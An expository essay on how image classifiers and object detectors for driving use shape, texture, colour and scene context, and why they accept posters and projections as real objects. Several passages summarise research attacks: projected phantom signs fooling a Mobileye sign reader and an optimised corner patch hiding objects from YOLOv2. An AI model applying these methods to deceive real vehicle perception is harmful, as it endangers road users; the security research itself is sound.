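The description of Waymo's public driving dataset lists vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists as the objects with camera boxes and refers to a separate specification for the details. The list alone doesn't settle whether a printed pedestrian counts. Annotators also marked points on the body, such as the nose, shoulders and knees, in camera images and in point clouds from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. These labels would be inconsistent for a life-size print of a person, which has a nose and knees in the camera image but is a flat panel in the point cloud.

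The nuScenes dataset, recorded in Boston and Singapore, uses lidar more directly. According to *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025), annotators used lidar and camera data together to give each object a three-dimensional box. The team then discarded every box that contained no lidar or radar points.

The rule was meant to remove hidden and distant objects, and it would not exclude pictures. A laser pulse also bounces off a poster, so a box around a printed person would contain points from the panel behind the ink. The annotators' three-dimensional view was probably a better safeguard, because a printed figure has no shape separate from the panel in that view. The nuImages companion set has 93,000 images with two-dimensional boxes, which can't show whether they contain a real body or a picture of one.

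Outsiders can rarely check how annotators handled such cases. Fong and colleagues write that developers usually outsource annotation to firms that don't disclose their quality checks, and that this was true of nuScenes. CVAT, a supplier of annotation software, advises customers to decide explicitly how to treat people on billboards, posters and screens, and its default is to leave them unlabelled.

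Training ordinarily treats an unlabelled poster as a negative example, which would push a detector to reject pictures. The claim that detectors were never taught to spot fakes is therefore too simple. Some datasets train detectors to accept certain pictures, others implicitly train them to reject pictures by leaving them unlabelled, and CityPersons excludes posters from training.

### When the label and the road disagree

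If annotators labelled people on posters as "person", a detector that boxes the actors in an advert on a bus is doing what it was trained to do, and it would be odd to call this a failure of perception. It is also the right answer for some uses, since somebody searching a photo library for dogs may well want the photos that show a dog on a poster.

The reply is that a driving system needs to know whether there is a body at that place that the car could hit. Developers use the label "person" as a substitute for this, and it is normally a good one. In the worked example, 9,900 of the 9,980 patches labelled "person", or 99.2 per cent, show real people.

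The two sides therefore disagree more about where the mistake lies than about the detector. If the labels are at fault, the pictures need to be relabeled and the detector retrained. The detector can stay as it is if the fault is in the software that treats a "person" box as proof of a person, but the system then needs a further check. Outsiders can't tell which fault applies to Tesla and Mobileye because they don't know how the companies label posters.

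The argument applies less clearly to road signs. A poster of a pedestrian is physically different from a pedestrian, but a stop sign is already a flat printed image. A good print of one on a metal plate may match a real sign in every feature, differing only in that no road authority put it there. Even perfect measurements of depth and material would not reveal this, but the surroundings or a map of the signs on that road might.

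### People and pictures

It seems unfair to fault a detector for mistakes that people also make. Painters have long fooled viewers with windows and doorways painted on flat walls, and shoppers sometimes mistake a mannequin for a member of staff.

These mistakes are exceptions, however. Someone who looks at a poster of a person normally sees the person and also sees that the poster is printed paper. The philosopher Richard Wollheim called this double awareness "twofoldness". The volunteers who judged line drawings for Biederman and colleagues relied on it when they said that an object was floating or too large, while knowing that they were looking at a drawing.

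A typical detector can't report both that something looks like a person and that it is a picture, because it has no class for "picture of a person". A lower confidence score doesn't distinguish the two cases, because a half-hidden real person may get the same score. A developer could add such a class, using examples from a dataset that labels depictions.

A painted doorway fools people most easily from one particular spot, at a distance and at a brief glance. When they walk past, or look from close up with both eyes, it is obvious that the wall is flat. A detector that works on single images from one camera is always in the position of a viewer standing still with one eye closed. The pictures in *PHANTOM* depend on viewpoint in the same way, and a person in the right place might well be fooled.

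The objection has some force for single images but much less for a moving car, which records many images from different positions and could compare them. None of the experiments on driving systems tested drivers and detectors on the same fakes under the same conditions, so we don't know how much better people would do.

### A comparison with face recognition

Face recognition shows the same difficulty more clearly. A program that compares a face with a stored record should find a match when it sees a photograph of the right person, because the photograph does show that person. But the match doesn't establish that the person is present, so many systems run a separate liveness test, which looks for depth, movement or skin texture. A bank can then reject a photograph of a customer even though the face matches.

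*Ghost Attack* (2026), a paper on fooling face recognition, compares face recognition systems with driving systems and describes both as "depth-collapsed", meaning that they take a flat image as evidence of a solid object. It also cites the phantom experiments as evidence that sensors become easier to fool as their resolution rises, but those experiments did not vary camera resolution, so they do not support this. A sharper camera would record more of a fake's detail, but also more of the brick or asphalt under it.

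The comparison with face unlock supports letting the detector assign the class and testing separately whether the object is physically present, but it is less helpful for designing that test. A phone's owner wants to pass, holds still at arm's length and can enter a code if face recognition fails, whereas a pedestrian may be 40 metres away with their back to the car and doesn't know a test is taking place.

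## Which features are matched: shape, texture and colour

The Mobileye device reported the traffic signs projected onto a tree as real signs, even though they had the texture of leaves. This is hard to reconcile with the view, popular for several years, that networks recognise objects mainly by texture, the fine pattern of a surface such as fur or brickwork.

Texture can help identify an object, as when grey, wrinkled skin suggests an elephant. It can also show what a surface is made of, as when leaves showing through a speed limit reveal that there is no metal plate. A network can learn the first use from class names alone, because wrinkled skin helps to separate elephants from cats. Training does little to teach the second use unless the labels separate fakes from real objects. A network could therefore rely heavily on texture to name objects and still never reject one for having the wrong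 surface.

Most texture experiments tested classifiers, which give a whole image one class name and draw no boxes. A classifier's class scores add up to 1, so elephant skin on a cat raises the score for "elephant" and lowers the score for "cat". A device that reads traffic signs presumably has no class for leaves, so leaves would lower a sign's score only if they hid its edges or made it look like background.

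### Recognition from small patches

Important evidence for texture comes from a classifier that has no information about how the parts of an object are arranged. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built it from ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. They shrank many of its filters so that the receptive field of its last layer was only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The largest of these receptive fields covers about 2 per cent of a 224 by 224 pixel image.

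The network, called BagNet, turns each patch *x*ᵢ into a list of 2,048 feature values, *f*(*x*ᵢ). It multiplies these by a set of weights *w* for each class *c* and averages the results over all *N* patches:

evidence for *c* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *w*_c · *f*(*x*ᵢ)

A BagNet averages the evidence for each class across the patches of an image and chooses the class with the most. Rearranging the patches would not change the averages, so the answer would be the same. Five loose bicycle wheels would give a BagNet more evidence of a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle would.

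The method works well on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. With 33-pixel patches, the network's top five guesses included the correct class for 87.6 per cent of the test images. With 17-pixel patches, the figure was 80.5 per cent, about the level of AlexNet, a network from 2012.

Brendel and Bethge also looked at which patches carried the most evidence. Beaks identified flamingos, and printed letters identified book jackets. For the tench, a large fish, the best evidence was often fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. Few of these are textures in the ordinary sense; a beak, for example, is a small shape. BagNets show that a computer can sort photographs without using the arrangement of parts, but that doesn't mean it sorts them by texture.

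Ordinary networks could use the arrangement of features, so researchers tested whether they do. One test used computed versions of images that kept the statistics of the features in VGG-16, an older network, but scrambled the layout. VGG-16 still classified 79.4 per cent of these versions correctly, compared with 90.1 per cent of the originals, while people found many of the scrambled versions very hard to recognise.

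In another test, Brendel and Bethge blanked out separate patches of an image, one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, if the patches are far enough apart, blanking them all out reduces the evidence by the sum of the separate reductions. The same was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between distant parts of the image, so the best networks of 2019 already resembled BagNets less.

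### A cat with the skin of an elephant

The claim about texture became famous through an experiment that set shape against texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one picture with the textures of another. They used it to make 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, such as a cat with elephant skin, from 16 everyday categories. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The networks' 1,000 classes were grouped into the same 16 categories.

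The researchers counted only answers that matched the shape or the texture. The shape bias is the percentage of these answers that matched the shape. It was 95.9 per cent for people and, among the networks, 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16.

Geirhos and colleagues then showed that training could reverse this preference. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81 per cent. Small patches were far less useful in the repainted set, where the BagNet with 9-pixel patches had the correct class in its top five for only 10.0 per cent of pictures, even after training on them, compared with 70.0 per cent of ordinary photographs. An ordinary ResNet-50 dropped from 92.9 to 79.0 per cent.

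Later work found serious problems with the cue-conflict images. Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, so elephant skin fills the background as well as covering the cat. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) gradually faded the background to white and found that the shape bias of every tested network rose at each step. A ResNet-50 trained without class labels, by a method called DINO, reached a shape bias of nearly 100 per cent. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) ran much the same test on the usual ResNet-50 and found that its preference for texture rose linearly with the amount of texture in the background. Enlarging the object also increased this preference. A larger object has more surface for each unit of outline, so enlarging it adds more pixels of texture than of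 shape.

Many of the images are also hard to recognise. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) let a group of convolutional networks choose from all their classes instead of 16. On average, the first choice matched the shape in 4 per cent of cases and the texture in 21 per cent. In the other three quarters or so, the networks named neither, and the standard score ignores those answers. People had trouble too. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, volunteers' agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures.

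Kim and colleagues add that shape bias, being a ratio, doesn't show how well a network uses either cue. A network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. They built a test from images that contain only one cue. It covers ten classes that people know mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten known mainly by texture, such as strawberries. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet correctly named 46 per cent of the shape images and 63 per cent of the texture images. The two halves use different classes, so the gap doesn't prove a preference for texture, but the networks can clearly use either cue on its own.

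### Taking away one cue at a time

A cue-conflict image shows which cue a network follows when two conflict. Ordinary photographs contain no such conflict, so for driving it is more useful to know which cues a network can do without. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* by weakening one cue in these photographs and measuring how much accuracy fell.

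Burgert and colleagues used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the tiles. To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a six-by-six grid. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to grey. Twenty people saw the same images for 200 milliseconds each and chose from a list of words. The researchers used words instead of icons because they suspected that the icons in the earlier experiment had nudged people towards shape.

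The results below are percentages of each network's own accuracy on the unaltered photographs, so 100 means no loss.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
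| CLIP, a transformer trained on images with captions | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |
| MobileNetV3, a small network | 80 | 22 | 76 | 86 |

Losing local shape harmed the standard ResNet-50 by far the most. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, so the difference between 28 and 62 per cent comes from training. CLIP came closest to the human results.

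The comparison between columns is less reliable because the alterations were not equally severe. By the researchers' measurements, the bilateral filter left about 52 per cent of the texture in an image, while shuffling the small tiles left only about 18 per cent of the shape. The standard ResNet-50 therefore kept 80 per cent of its accuracy with about half the texture still present, and might have kept much less with none. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces cues without eliminating them, and Kim and colleagues criticise it for not fully accounting for fine texture.

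Shuffling also cuts through small features. In a 224-pixel image, the finer grid's tiles are about 37 pixels wide, so only about 3 per cent of all possible 33-pixel patches, the size used by the largest BagNet, lie wholly inside one tile. With the coarser grid, about 44 per cent do. The finer grid therefore breaks up most beaks, eyes and wheels as well as moving them. This fits the conclusion that local shape matters, but some of the loss may come from the new edges between tiles.

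Despite their contrasting titles, both experiments suggest that ordinary convolutional networks get much of their evidence from small parts. A BagNet recognises a flamingo by its beak, for example, and Burgert and colleagues would call the beak local shape. The papers differ on whether to call this evidence texture. The cue-conflict test could not settle this because its textures contained pieces of shape, such as the outlines of the bottles in a "bottle texture".

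Burgert and colleagues also repeated the test on other kinds of images. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, which makes sense for classes such as fields and housing estates. Networks appear to use whichever features best separate their classes. Speed limit signs differ from each other in their digits, and from most other signs in their round outline, so these small shapes would be much more useful to a network trained to read them than the texture of painted metal.

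### Tests of the whole shape

Shuffling an image's tiles can't fully separate recognising parts from recognising their arrangement, because a network may succeed on a shuffled image by using a few intact parts. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that can't be solved from the parts alone.

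Researchers used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, arranged to form a wolf in one picture, for example, and an elephant in the other. A network scores a point only if it names both pictures correctly. A network that only counts pieces gets the same evidence from both, so it can name at most one correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed about 1.2 per cent of the time.

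ResNet-50 scored 16.67 per cent. The BagNets scored between 1.4 and 5.5 per cent, which suggests that the joins between pieces don't reveal the answer. The best networks came close to human performance. SigLIP, a transformer trained to match images with text, scored 77.78 per cent, while a transformer of the same type trained only on class names scored 23.61 per cent. The two were almost equally accurate on ImageNet. The published scores are all multiples of 1/72, so the test probably has 72 pairs. That is too few to rank networks with similar scores, but the gap between 17 correct pairs and 56 is too large to be due to chance.

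Doshi and colleagues also tested networks trained on repainted pictures like those of Geirhos and colleagues. This training greatly increased their shape bias but hardly changed their anagram scores. These networks had evidently learned to ignore texture without learning much about how the parts fit together.

To find out how the better networks succeed, the researchers limited attention in DINOv2, a transformer that scored 61.11 per cent. DINOv2 divides an image into 256 small squares. The score fell sharply when each square could draw only on neighbours one or two steps away, especially when the limit applied to the middle layers, but hardly changed when each could draw only on more distant squares. ResNet-50 showed no comparable shift from parts to wholes. Even its last layer represented a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces as more similar than two wolves made of different pieces.

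This is compatible with the tile-shuffling results, in which CLIP, another transformer trained on images and text, kept 96 per cent of its accuracy after the researchers disrupted the global shape. A network can be good at using an arrangement and still not need it when the parts are informative enough. The same is true of people, who recognised 97 per cent as many coarsely shuffled photographs as originals.

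A detector that perceived whole shapes better would be more likely to reject a heap of loose wheels. It would be little better at rejecting a good picture of a pedestrian, in which the head, trunk and legs are all in the right places. It might even accept cruder pictures, because a simple outline preserves the arrangement of parts while leaving out almost everything else. People recognise line drawings easily for the same reason.

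### What is known about detectors

Detectors often start from a classifier's weights, so the results above are relevant to them. But a detector also has to find where an object ends, and it scores small regions that may contain only a few dozen pixels of a person. There is less direct evidence on detectors.

Geirhos and colleagues tested the detector Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC with four versions of ResNet-50. They measured mean average precision, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds and averages the result over the classes. The version trained on ordinary photographs scored 70.7 per cent. The version trained on both ordinary and repainted pictures scored 74.0, and further training on ordinary photographs raised this to 75.1. They suggest that shape helps because the labelled boxes follow an object's outline.

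The fourth version casts doubt on this explanation. It was trained only on repainted pictures and had a strong shape bias of 81 per cent, but it scored 70.6, no better than the ordinary version. The improvement appeared only after training on both sets, so it may have come from the greater variety of pictures.

*Trapped in texture bias?* (2024) compared many systems for instance segmentation, a task similar to detection, in which the network marks the pixels of each object. Most showed a noticeable texture bias, but they also used contours. Deeper networks and some designs, including YOLACT++ and SOLOv2, performed better on altered textures.

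The most direct evidence on road signs comes from tests of Mobileye's sign reader. The group at Ben-Gurion University tested the Mobileye 630 PRO with projected signs before their work on advertisements. *MobilBye* (Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues, 2019), like the later paper, reports that the device accepted every wrongly coloured sign, including a speed limit in black and white. The group also changed the outline of a speed limit sign to a triangle, rectangle, pentagon, hexagon, star, arrow and irregular polygon, and the device detected none of the seven.

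This comparison, which the later paper lacks, suggests that the round outline is necessary, at least for this kind of sign. Nassi and colleagues go further and conclude that the device uses only the shape. They varied the lighting, with 20 drives for every hour of the day, and the device recognised the projected signs most reliably in the evening and at night. But they used a white screen in all these tests, so the results can't show whether the surface matters.

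They also projected speed limits that don't exist. The device displayed 69 as 60, 71 as 70, 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110. The first digit was correct every time, and the last digit was also correct for 180 and 190. The device seems to have matched each number to the most similar limit it could recognise. But it displayed nothing for 27, 43, 150 or 200, so a rough resemblance was not always enough.

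These results largely explain why the device reported the sign projected on the tree. Leaves change the fine pattern inside a projected sign, but the ring and number can remain readable. If the device matches mainly the ring and number, the texture of the leaves would not stop it from reporting the sign. This is an inference, since Mobileye hasn't published how the device works and nobody has measured how much of the ring and number must remain visible for detection.

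Benchmarks can also encourage detectors to accept depictions. *COCO-O* (2023) tests detectors on unfamiliar kinds of images, including sketches, cartoons, paintings, tattoos and handmade objects. These contain about 22,000 of its 26,624 labelled boxes, and the rest are in photographs of bad weather. The benchmark uses the ordinary class names from COCO, so a detector gains credit for labelling a tattoo of a dog "dog". This is a reasonable test of whether a detector has learned what dogs look like, but a developer who used it to choose a detector for a car would favour models that accept drawings as objects.

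### Missing colour and wrong colour

The Mobileye device can evidently accept a fake with the wrong colours, even though the feature-matching argument includes colour among the features that a fake shares with the real object. Tests on other networks show when colour matters.

Missing colour, as in a grey image, may affect recognition differently from misleading colour, as in a blue stop sign. *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (2020) tests networks on objects in normal colours, in grey and in wrong colours. It cites experiments in which people named objects fastest in their normal colours, more slowly in grey and slowest in wrong colours. Colour helped people mainly with natural objects such as fruit and had little effect on manufactured ones such as aeroplanes.

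Classifiers usually lose little accuracy without colour. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks recognised grey versions of their object photographs as well as the originals. Burgert and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 kept 92 per cent of its accuracy without colour. Grey images still contain the differences in brightness that make up most edges, so a red ring on a white sign becomes a dark ring on a light one.

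Pedestrian detection seems to depend somewhat more on colour. *Understanding the Impact of Edge Cases from Occluded Pedestrians for ML Systems* (2022) tested a detector on greyscale images without retraining it. Its mean average precision for pedestrians fell from 0.874 to 0.814, and the share of pedestrians it missed rose to 14.3 per cent. Versions trained to find only the upper or lower half of the body showed similar losses. The researchers conclude that colour is important to these networks. However, some of the loss may have occurred because the detector was trained on colour images, and a detector trained on greyscale images might recover part of it.

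How much colour helps a detector also depends on the setting. *Comprehensive Analysis of the Object Detection Pipeline on UAVs* (2022) compared colour and grey images for detectors used on drones. In VisDrone, a dataset with many cars, colour gave no clear benefit, which the researchers attribute to cars coming in any colour. In the aerial dataset DOTA, only the largest networks made use of colour. In SeaDronesSee, which shows people and boats on open water, every network did better with colour because it helped separate objects from the sea.

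Colour matters to a detector when it separates a class from its surroundings or from other classes. A detector can learn to recognise road signs without colour, because the colours mostly repeat what the outline and symbol already show. This is surprising, since authorities choose the colours to help drivers tell signs apart.

It is unclear how colour affects the detection of a projected pedestrian. The Model X detected the figure despite the tint of the road, but nobody has reported projecting the same figure in several colours to see whether the car still brakes. The tests on grey images suggest that wrong colours might somewhat lower the detector's score for a pedestrian, but not that colour alone would make it reject the figure.

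### Patterns that match without an object

Optimised patterns are a clearer case of feature matching than fake signs, because even a poor fake sign looks like a sign to a person, while an optimised pattern may not look like any object.

An optimised pattern comes from reversing training, so that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change until the score for a chosen class is high. Nothing in this calculation requires the result to look like the object, so it can be coloured noise that produces the same responses in the later layers as a real object would. The scrambled images that VGG-16 still recognised came from a related calculation, which matched the statistics of the network's features instead of raising a class score.

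Such patterns show that the right responses inside a network are enough for a match, even without an outline or arrangement of parts recognisable to a person. They also limit the claim that detectors go by shape. A detector may use shape on ordinary photographs, because photographs of pedestrians contain pedestrian shapes, but its score can also rise for combinations of pixels that never occur in photographs.

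An optimised pattern is a poor guide to a detector's everyday mistakes because it exploits the weights of a particular network and may have little effect on another. Printing or projecting the pattern also changes its colours and brightness, and the camera adds noise. These changes can spoil an effect that depends on fine differences between pixels. A photograph of a person doesn't depend on such fine differences, because it contains the features that any detector of people has to learn.

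Accidental matches also happen in ordinary, unoptimised photographs. Brendel and Bethge found a picture of a cleaver that both VGG-16 and a BagNet classified as a Granny Smith apple. The patches that most supported the apple label showed the curved green edges of a sliced cucumber.

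## What detectors do with the surrounding scene

Nassi and colleagues projected signs onto a tree and concluded from the results that the Mobileye device ignores a sign's surroundings. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Don't let the information slip away* that research detectors in the YOLO family and among the successors of DETR concentrate on objects and neglect the background. Taken literally, this is hard to believe, because receptive fields usually extend beyond the box and background pixels therefore enter the calculation. Whether detectors ignore context depends on what counts as using it.

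A detector is influenced by context if changing the pixels outside an object changes its box, class or score. It uses context as an expectation if it tends to score a class higher in scenes where that class is common and lower where it is rare. It checks an object against its context if it rejects an otherwise acceptable object because the object doesn't fit the scene, for example when nothing holds it up. Influence is a very weak property, because even coloured noise in a corner of the image could change a score without providing any information about which objects belong in the scene.

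### Context as an expectation

*Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection* (2024) describes statistics a detector can use: which objects appear together, their relative positions, and their relative sizes. These resemble some of Biederman's relations, but they are frequencies rather than rules.

Networks easily learn how often different kinds of objects appear in particular surroundings. *On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding* (2018) uses a network to predict which kind of object belongs in a box when every pixel inside the box is masked. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which a classifier was still right about half the time with the object removed from the image, compared with 11 per cent for guessing.

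In an ideal calculation, an expectation multiplies the evidence from an object's appearance:

odds that the object is there = appearance ratio × odds for such a scene

The appearance ratio is how much more often a patch like this one occurs when the object is there than when it is not. Suppose this ratio is 1,000 for a patch that looks like a person, and the odds of a person at that spot on a pavement are 1 to 10. Multiplying the two gives combined odds of 100 to 1 in favour. For an equally clear elephant in a living room, the starting odds might be 1 to 100,000, which makes the combined odds 100 to 1 against. These numbers are invented, and a detector doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but training on labelled photographs can push its scores in the same direction.

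Adding scene context to detectors has usually improved them only slightly. *Exploring the Bounds of the Utility of Context for Object Detection* (Barnea and Ben-Shahar, 2017) collected results from 12 papers that added contextual reasoning to a detector, usually by computing a new score from the old one and a measure of how well the scene supports the class. On PASCAL VOC, most methods improved a few classes substantially, such as horses and trains, but for most classes the majority of methods gained less than 2 points of average precision out of 100.

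One explanation Barnea and Ben-Shahar cite is that detectors produce few false detections that are both confident and out of context. This also helps explain why training doesn't teach detectors to check whether an object fits its scene, since ordinary photographs contain few fakes that such a check would catch. When a real object appears in an odd place, annotators still label it, so the loss pushes the detector to accept it. Mosaic augmentation, introduced with YOLOv4, goes further by stitching several training images together and requiring the detector to find every object in the result. *AIDOVECL* (2024) warns that this can combine objects that do not naturally coexist.

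Li and colleagues tried to help detectors use the background better by adding a module trained to recognise nine kinds of it, such as grass, road and sky. By their own measurements, the module raised the mean average precision of one version of RT-DETR from 48.9 to 54.6, but raised that of a larger, newer version only from 53.4 to 53.7. It also added about 3 million parameters and used additional training data. The results suggest that some detectors could get more from the background, but they don't show that those detectors got nothing from it before.

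### Interference from the background

Changing an object's surroundings can make a detector miss it, even when the change has nothing to do with what belongs in the scene. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (Saha, Subramanya and colleagues, 2019) tested the detector YOLOv2 on PASCAL VOC photographs with a pattern in the top left corner, optimised to hide one class of object. The pattern covered less than 6 per cent of the image and did not overlap any object of that class. Mean average precision still fell from 76.0 to 55.4. Average precision fell by about 35 points each for aeroplanes and trains, about 16 for people and only 5 for dining tables.

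Three harmless patches in the same corner served as controls. The score was 76.3 with a white square, 76.2 with random noise and 75.9 with an ordinary out-of-context patch, so an odd but unoptimised addition to the scene had almost no effect on the detection of other objects. The optimised pattern worked because it exploited the network's weights. A person looking at the image would find the scene just as suitable for an aeroplane as before.

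Saha and colleagues also tried to remove the surrounding scene's influence by shrinking the filters in the later layers of one version of YOLOv2, which narrowed its receptive field. This version scored 59.6 with or without a pattern in the corner, while the unaltered detector scored 76.9 on the same images without a pattern. The loss of context does not account for all of this 17-point gap, because smaller filters also reduce what the network can learn and leave large objects only partly inside the receptive field.

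A gentler method penalised the network during training when a box's score depended on features outside the box. This version scored 64.8 with the pattern, compared with 56.2 for ordinary YOLOv2. It scored 76.1 on clean images, less than one point below ordinary YOLOv2, which suggests that YOLOv2 could recognise most objects in ordinary photographs while relying less on their surroundings. But the pattern still lowered its score by 11 points, so much of the surroundings' influence remained.

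### Recognising an object without its surroundings

*Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (Meivar and Avidan, 2026) used image retrieval to measure how much networks depend on an object's usual surroundings. The researchers took about 3,200 objects from COCO and used ten networks to search for similar objects among some 845,000 others. For each object, they averaged the network's features over the object's area and checked whether the closest match belonged to the same class. They then painted everything outside the object grey and searched again, averaging over the same area.

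ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, found a correct match for 68.2 per cent of the objects in full photographs and 45.0 per cent of the objects on a grey background, so it kept 66 per cent of its accuracy with the object's pixels alone. The ten networks kept between 28 and 67 per cent. A transformer trained similarly to ConvNeXt-L kept 59 per cent. The background can therefore affect an object's features through wide receptive fields as well as through attention across the whole image.

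Object size mattered far more than the type of network. ConvNeXt-L kept 92 per cent of its accuracy for the largest third of the objects and 24 per cent for the smallest third. A distant pedestrian or sign covers few pixels, so a detector built on such a network would probably depend most on the scene for these objects.

A grey surface is itself a kind of background, so the other 34 per cent of ConvNeXt-L's accuracy did not necessarily come from knowing which objects belong in which scenes. Meivar and Avidan found that features from objects on grey drifted towards those of objects photographed against plain backgrounds, and kites, which people usually photograph against the sky, became the most common wrong match. Pasting objects into random real scenes also lowered accuracy for all ten networks, so the grey was not the only problem. The study tested networks used as the first stage of many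 vision systems, not complete detectors, and its searches always compared the altered objects with objects in natural photographs.

### The elephant in the living room

In a well-known early experiment, *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an elephant out of one COCO photograph and pasted it at various positions in a photograph of a living room. The detector, a version of Faster R-CNN, was among the strongest of the time. It missed the elephant in five of the eleven positions they show and called it a chair in another. Its detections elsewhere in the room changed too. It no longer detected a cup and some books, and its label for a chair changed to couch.

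Rosenfeld and colleagues measured how common the distant changes were by sliding pasted objects across 29 images in steps of 5 pixels. They counted a position as affected if the average overlap between the original boxes and the matching new ones fell below 0.5. This happened at 20.6 per cent of all positions, but at only 4.5 per cent of those where the pasted object covered none of the original objects. Most of the larger changes therefore occurred when the pasted object covered part of an original one. At a very strict threshold of 0.99, 22.4 per cent of the positions without any covering were affected, but this includes cases where the boxes had barely moved.

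The researchers favour interference between features as the explanation. Their example is a partly hidden cat that YOLOv3 labelled as a zebra. Blanking everything outside the bounding box did not change the label. When they also blanked the non-cat pixels inside the box, the label became "cat", and when they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, it became "dog". Sensible expectations about cats would not produce this sequence, since random noise is not evidence about whether a dog is likely.

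Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that cutting and pasting creates abrupt edges that natural photographs lack. They also did not paste the same elephant into a savannah, which would have shown how much of the failure was due to the living room. When they copied objects within a single photograph, so that the combination of classes was already familiar, detections changed in similar ways. The experiment is good evidence that the rest of an image influences detections, but it can't show whether the detector missed the elephant because elephants are rare in living rooms.

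### Replacing the background

Such a comparison needs many objects, many scenes and a measure of how well each object fits its scene. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) built such a benchmark from the 4,952 COCO validation images that contain labelled objects. The published set has 131,885 images, of which 24,121 are unaltered copies for comparison. In the rest, they moved, resized or rotated one object, or replaced the background with a plain colour, a gradient or blurry noise. The total excludes further images with natural backgrounds, which they generated during the tests.

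They tested Faster R-CNN, the one-stage detector YOLO26M, and three relatives of DETR (Deformable DETR, RF-DETR and D-FINE). For the main test with natural backgrounds, they took 1,079 photographs with one labelled object each and pasted each object into 30 new scenes. They chose scenes in which a detector had found no objects, so that any box in the new image could be traced to the pasted object.

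The relative score is the average precision over all versions of an alteration, divided by the average precision on the original images. A score of 1 means no loss. The other columns give the change in misses and in false positives per image, counting only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.25.

| Detector, on natural backgrounds | Relative score | Misses | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 0.81 | +90% | −61% |
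| D-FINE | 0.87 | +152% | −33% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.89 | +227% | −42% |
| RF-DETR | 0.78 | +184% | −53% |
| YOLO26M | 0.93 | +159% | −48% |

The percentage increases in misses look large partly because good detectors miss few objects to begin with. A detector that went from missing 10 objects in 100 to missing 33 would show an increase of 230 per cent. Still, all five detectors overlooked real objects more often in an unfamiliar setting, and they did not start to report objects that were not there. This is the opposite of the problem with posters and projections.

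False positives may have fallen because the new backgrounds offered less to detect by mistake, rather than because the detectors became more selective. The original photographs contain background clutter and objects that annotators overlooked, whereas the team chose the new backgrounds for their lack of detectable objects. Even a detector that made no use of context should therefore produce fewer false positives on them. Plain colours, which offer still less to detect, reduced false positives by an average of 41 per cent.

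Removing the scene also caused fewer extra misses than replacing it. On plain colours, misses rose by 13 per cent on average, and YOLO26M missed slightly fewer objects than before. In a separate test on images with several objects, new natural backgrounds increased misses by between 24 and 72 per cent, and every detector did worse than on plain colours. The tests are not perfectly comparable, because one counted a single chosen object per image and the other counted all of them. But if detectors mainly needed a suitable scene to support their detections, removing the scene should have caused many more misses. A new natural scene probably causes some of the extra misses by adding features that interfere with the object's own.

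### A scale of compatibility

To measure how well an object suits a scene, Zlotnikov and colleagues used normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI. For an object class *o* and a type of place *p*, it is

NPMI = log₂[P(*o*, *p*) / (P(*o*) P(*p*))] / −log₂ P(*o*, *p*)

Here P(*o*, *p*) is the share of all images that show that type of place and contain the object. If the two are unrelated, this equals P(*o*) times P(*p*), and the NPMI is 0. Suppose 10 per cent of images contain a boat and 10 per cent show a harbour. The NPMI is 0 if 1 per cent show both, about 0.54 if 5 per cent do, and about −0.33 if 0.1 per cent do. It ranges from −1 to 1. In the benchmark, pizza scores 0.87 with pizzerias, about 0 with indoor pubs and −0.18 with Zen gardens.

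The team calculated these values from about 1.8 million photographs of 365 types of place, using another detector, YOLO-World, to find the objects. If that detector tends to miss objects in unusual places, rare combinations will look even rarer than they are. The scale also doesn't measure support, position or size, so a pizza on the ceiling of a pizzeria would still have a value of 0.87.

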